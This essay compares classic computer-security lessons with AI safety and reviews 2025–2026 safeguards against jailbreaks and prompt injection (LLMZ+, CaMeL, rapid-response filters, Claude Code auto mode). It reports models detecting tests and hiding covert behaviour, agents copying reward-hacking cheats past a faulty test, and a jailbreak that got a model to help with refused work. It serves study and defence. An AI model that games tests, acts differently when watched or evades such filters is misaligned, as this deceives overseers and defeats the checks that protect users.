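*Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures* made the comparison in 2022. Its pseudonymous author, elspood, had worked in security, on both attack and defence, since September 2000.

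One client hired elspood for a penetration test every year, and every report included the same cross-site scripting flaw, which let an attacker put code into a web form so that it ran in another visitor's browser. The proper fix is output encoding, which converts whatever a user typed so that the browser displays it as text rather than running it. The client instead wrote a filter to catch the attack in the latest report. The next year elspood used a different attack, and the filter grew more complicated. Errata Security had defended testing on the ground that a good customer fixes the cause, but this client paid for tests for years without doing so.

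Yet elspood heads the advice "Blacklists Are Useless, But Make Them Anyway". The software industry tried many wrong cures for cross-site scripting before most people understood the right one, which is to encode output rather than filter input. Nobody knows which further example will finally persuade someone to make that change. This is a better case for listing threats than any Ranum considered. He judged a list by what it blocks, but elspood values it as research material even after it has failed as a defence.

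elspood also spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible for a developer to introduce, and found solutions that would scale for "only roughly 80%" of web application vulnerabilities. Buffer overflows, for instance, disappeared from web applications once developers lost direct access to memory management. The figure is one practitioner's estimate, with no count behind it, but it fits what Google later found with Rust. Ranum could be pleased with 80%. elspood presents it as a disappointment, and doubts that AI researchers would accept similar limits on what their tools can do.

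### Whether there is a second try

In Ranum's seven-line program, the company gets hacked and goes back to line 10. It survives to patch again, often without suffering much. elspood recalls that the retailer TJX paid millions in fines after one of the largest data breaches in history, and that its share price soon recovered.

elspood expects no such recovery from a powerful AI that goes wrong. Researchers will have to imagine the failures in advance, because the first real one "has a high chance of killing us". Yudkowsky's phrase for this in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is the "first critical try". He doesn't think the problem is impossible, and suggests that people could solve it if they had a hundred years to learn from their mistakes.

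If they are right, the case for secure design is much stronger for AI than it was for Internet Explorer, but designers also lose their best way to learn it, which is from real failures. Web developers understood output encoding only after many real attacks. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* takes as its model engineers who have to find flaws before anything breaks. If NASA learned that a probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, it would fix the bug without asking how likely that was, because the crash shows that the design is wrong. Ranum took the same view of any security hole. But NASA's engineers know what a probe is supposed to do, and even their missions sometimes fail.

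Developers get many tries that aren't "critical," because the models are too weak to do lasting damage. Those tries help if their lessons carry over to stronger systems, but Yudkowsky claims that patches mostly won't carry over.

### Who is attacking?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at around 5%, thinks computer security is the wrong model for training an AI to have good values. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that training has no attacker. When a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it until it blocks almost none, which soon happens, but a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time keeps working because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it. Pope calls such a method very close to a full solution. He adds that nobody would raise children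 by trying to prove that they will have exactly the right goals.

Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that a clever prompter could easily get past ChatGPT's rules, but he notes that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) compare the contest over prompts with the long struggle over memory flaws in C, and expect attackers to keep winning until developers build security in from the start. Pope's objection mostly doesn't apply to this comparison, since he accepts that users attack models.

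It weakens Yudkowsky's wider claim more, though Coral's calculation partly answers it. Training searches for behaviour that scores well, so it can find a loophole in the scoring without any hostility. The other reply is that a misaligned AI would be an adversary even if the process that made it was not. Williams-King and colleagues note that some malicious software behaves well when it detects a test machine, and that an AI could do the same. Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would create a hostile intelligence, but denies that this possibility makes today's training adversarial. He and Yudkowsky both want methods that never create such a system, but Yudkowsky thinks this is much harder to achieve.

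Whether 99% is good enough depends on whether people can survive the other 1%. If developers train 50 powerful systems, each with an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one bad system is about 40%. Pope's optimism looks reasonable if the other systems can help contain a bad one, but much less so if people can't recover from a single failure. A reader of his post pointed out that the AI would also have to succeed on its first attempt, since a failed attack would alarm everyone and give people the second try that elspood thinks they won't get.

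Pope also disputes that fixes break as systems improve. He writes that new techniques for making AI more capable have usually worked alongside the existing methods for controlling it, and he expects that to continue. This record is evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, but it comes from models that people could still correct, and the prediction is mainly about models that are past that point.

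### Proof of concept

Ranum's fourth dumb idea was that hacking is cool. The AI safety writers mostly side with Schneier here. Arbital, for example, advises asking anyone who claims to be an expert which safety proposals they have broken.

The pseudonymous writer lc goes further in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). "POC || GTFO" is security slang for "show a working attack or go away". lc argues that it is far too easy to invent an attack that sounds convincing, and that people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. The security field guarded against this by giving status only to people who demonstrated a failure. So rewarding people who break things, which Ranum blamed for encouraging criminals, also helped the field tell which dangers were real.

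lc illustrates this with fingerd, a 1980s network program written in C. In the first version of the story, a guest at a party warns its developer that an overlong message might overwrite the program's code. They agree to protect that area of memory, which turns out to be the wrong one. In the second version the developer demands proof. The guest spends eight weeks on a working attack, learns that the danger lies elsewhere, and they protect the right area. A later attacker still gets in by another route. lc admits that the deeper fault was a language that permitted such errors at all, so even in lc's own example, demonstration produces a better patch and not a better design.

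The objection is still serious for Yudkowsky and elspood, because no one has demonstrated their worst cases. A later reviewer of lc's post replied that nobody should want a working example of a misaligned superintelligence, and suggested a gentler rule, that people should either prove their claim or admit they're unsure. Researchers can demonstrate milder failures in models they can still switch off.

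## AI safeguards of 2025 and 2026 measured against the six ideas

The comparisons that follow are an interpretation except where a named source makes them, since Ranum's six ideas are not a standard test for AI. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), a position paper from Purdue University and IBM Research, makes some of them. It argues that developers of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, should adopt old rules such as least privilege and complete mediation (checking every access), both from Saltzer and Schroeder's list.

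### Filters that look for attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection attack, an AI system follows instructions in text it should have treated only as data, such as a line hidden in a web page. Companies defend against jailbreaks with misuse filters, which screen a model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. They defend against prompt injection with detectors that scan incoming text for planted instructions.

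Both mostly enumerate badness. *LLMZ+* (Pawelek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares such filters to anti-malware products, which depend on definitions that somebody has to keep updating. It warns that a filter with old definitions can fail silently, so its owner feels safe while new attacks get through. Ranum described nearly the same symptom in antivirus software, though the paper doesn't cite him.

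The comparison slightly understates what modern filters can do. A filter trained on examples of attacks can also recognise similar ones, so it needs fewer updates than a list of exact signatures, but it still allows whatever it doesn't recognise.

### Two designs that begin from default deny

LLMZ+ applies the last rule of a well-run firewall, "deny all", to a company's chatbot. A second language model, the guard, reads every message sent to the chatbot and passes on only those that it can fully interpret, that sound like natural customer-service conversation, and that concern the company's business. The guard also checks the chatbot's replies.

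Pawelek and colleagues tested this on a financial company's chatbot, where customers logged in and checked their balances. Its purpose was nearly as narrow as that of the bank website for which Ranum listed every valid URL. The guard gave each message a risk score from 0 to 10, and the operator chose the score at which to block. The smallest guard model often misclassified harmless messages containing dates, addresses or social security numbers. A larger one, combined with a limit on message length, made no mistakes at any threshold.

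The test used only 71 messages. Even if all of them had been attacks, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 4%. The attacks also came from a public collection, so the result doesn't show how LLMZ+ would do against someone who had studied it. The guard is itself a language model that has to judge what is relevant, whereas a URL is either on Ranum's list or not.

The company also has to run that second model. Either customers wait for its result, or both models run at once, which doubles the computing and leaves a small risk that the chatbot acts before the second model flags a problem.

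*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL in 2025 for agents with more varied work. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest sales figures to a colleague whose address is in a shared file. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the request and the file together, and may treat a sentence an attacker added to the file as part of the request.

CaMeL uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, which is quarantined, reads the file and returns the address. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every action, which might forbid sending sales figures to an address outside the company. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which grants or withholds a whole capability, so an agent that may send email at all can be tricked into sending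 the wrong email.

CaMeL's security depends heavily on its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in new runs with the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent became far less useful. Even with no defence and no attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 63.2% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test set, according to *AutoDojo* (2026).

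*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight filters. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before it has seen any results, so somebody has to document in advance what every tool's output looks like. This resembles the work of finding out what 150 people in an office need from their network. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the documentation a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

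CaMeL can't help when the user tells an agent to follow the wrong text. If the user asks it to make whatever payment a document specifies, the document is part of the user's instruction. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems failed on mostly the same few cases, and concludes that this is a limit of the whole approach.

### When nobody can write the list

Pawelek and colleagues say that LLMZ+ doesn't cover general-purpose assistants. A bank knows what its customers want from a chatbot, but people ask a general assistant about anything from tax law to physics homework, so its developer has no short list of uses to approve, comparable to Ranum's 30 programs. Approving a broad category such as "programming" wouldn't keep attackers out, because their requests can also involve programming.

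Katie Moussouris made a version of this argument in June 2026. TechFinitive's *Don't panic, says Katie Moussouris* credits her with persuading Microsoft, and then the Pentagon, to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Researchers had got Anthropic's Fable 5 to help with security work that it had initially refused. The US government responded with an export control, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos, from everyone.

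Anthropic had asked Moussouris for her opinion of the research. Writing for her consultancy, Luta Security, she argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model less useful for defence. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to find it, understand it and test the repair, and most of that work also helps an attacker. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so few people could check her account of it, but the overlap between repair and attack doesn't depend on the paper's details.

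Defensive work and an attack can look almost identical in writing. According to CTech, the difference lies in who is asking, which system they control and what authority they have. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, faced this problem while investigating an attack. Commercial safeguards hindered its investigators, so they used an open model on their own machines.

An AI company could copy Ranum's firewall rule for named users and give verified defenders more help than it gives strangers. Listing people is easier than listing good uses, but the company then has to check identities and detect stolen accounts.

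### Patching at speed

Developers who can't list the good uses can at least try to block the bad ones quickly. By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured how well a developer could recover after seeing a few attacks.

Researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 variations per strategy, and the researchers retrained an input filter on them. The success rate of new attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used altered strategies that the filter hadn't seen. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

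About 12% of attacks still got through after retraining without the variations, compared with 1.3% after retraining that included them. A simpler defence that matched text patterns did well against the original strategies but much worse against the altered ones. The retrained filter is closer than pattern matching to the deeper repairs that Errata Security recommended.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer would notice a jailbreak after it succeeded. They warned that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause substantial harm. Rapid response suits small failures, or misuse that takes enough exchanges for the developer to step in.

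Anthropic tried a similar loop in 2026 on auto mode, a filter that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. Apollo Research, a safety lab, spent two weeks red teaming the filter, which means deliberately trying to make it fail so that Anthropic could fix the faults. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), engineers strengthened the filter mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened filter caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

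Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks and the old filter missed 120. The new one catches 60 of these but misses about 18 that the old one caught, which leaves 78. The new mistakes cancel nearly a third of the gain, but the repair is still well worth making. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In this case, paying people to break things, which Ranum disliked, improved the defence against attacks nobody had shown the engineers.

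Models themselves have also become harder to fool. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with it off. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded without its own reviewing filter and 5.8% with it. The attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model, so attacks tuned to the newer ones might succeed more often. The results are still good evidence for Ranum's opponents, because nearly all the attacks on the Claude models failed even though the models had no list of permitted actions.

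Test scores are harder to trust when a model can detect that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained models against covert behaviour, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for. The models also increasingly detected tests. A lower rate of covert behaviour could therefore mean that the training worked, or that the models behave better when they detect a test. Such detection would make line 10 of Ranum's seven-line program, the search for holes, less reliable, because the search would find fewer holes whether or not any had been fixed.

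### A rejected cheat can still spread

Agents that work in teams can also spread reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and forbade them to cheat to pass it. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, but 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

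Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked "rejected", and 34% of the agents who saw them also cheated. The rejections probably helped, since a larger share copied an accepted cheat, but 34% is still about five times the rate for agents working alone.

The reviewer dealt with each cheat but left the faulty test in place. Honest code still failed, and the record still showed the code that had passed by cheating. This resembles Ranum's complaint about researchers who publish security holes, because every agent learned from the record a trick that most would not otherwise have tried.

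Warnings from teammates worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest teammate posted a warning in the chat, and to 2 after a second warning. Replacing the agent also helped. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. A fresh agent working from their notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents with no such history.

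Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so cheating doesn't always spread. Vaid studied only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't establish how often a first cheat would arise in ordinary work.

### Asking the user

Claude Code normally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so even careful users would have approved most of them. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read the plans but approved prompts without reading them.

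Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers became less reliable as the prompts accumulated, refusing the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

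The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Real sessions showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

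On 14 August Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This change takes the decision away from users, as Ranum wanted to do with email attachments.

Auto mode uses both an allowlist and a blocklist. Claude may always use a short list of tools that can't change anything, and may edit files inside the user's project, where mistakes are easy to reverse. A second model judges everything else against more than 20 rules about what to block. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. That search could lead it to the nearest unblocked strategy, so after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

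An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which is good advice if they read the changes.

### Letting somebody else go first

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay.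 As an experiment, whenever a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to research more capable ones.

Anthropic was doing the security work first, as Ranum advised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping altogether, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

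The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects the 14-day wait to have more effect if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

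*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting, because the best model they already have is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

All these figures come from one model of events that nobody has observed. They also measure how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, which is not Amodei's stated purpose. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive only three days later.

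Ranum's advice to avoid haste by letting other companies go first suited wireless networking, because a company that installed it too early mostly harmed itself. If an AI developer releases a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, the developer keeps the profit, but people who never used the model are in as much danger as its customers. A careful developer also cannot learn from watching a competitor lose control of a powerful system if the damage reaches them both.

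Ranum's advice to wait still works when only the buyer would be harmed. A company deciding whether to trust a coding agent with its files can wait and ask earlier users whether the agent deleted theirs, perhaps for no more than the price of a steak dinner.
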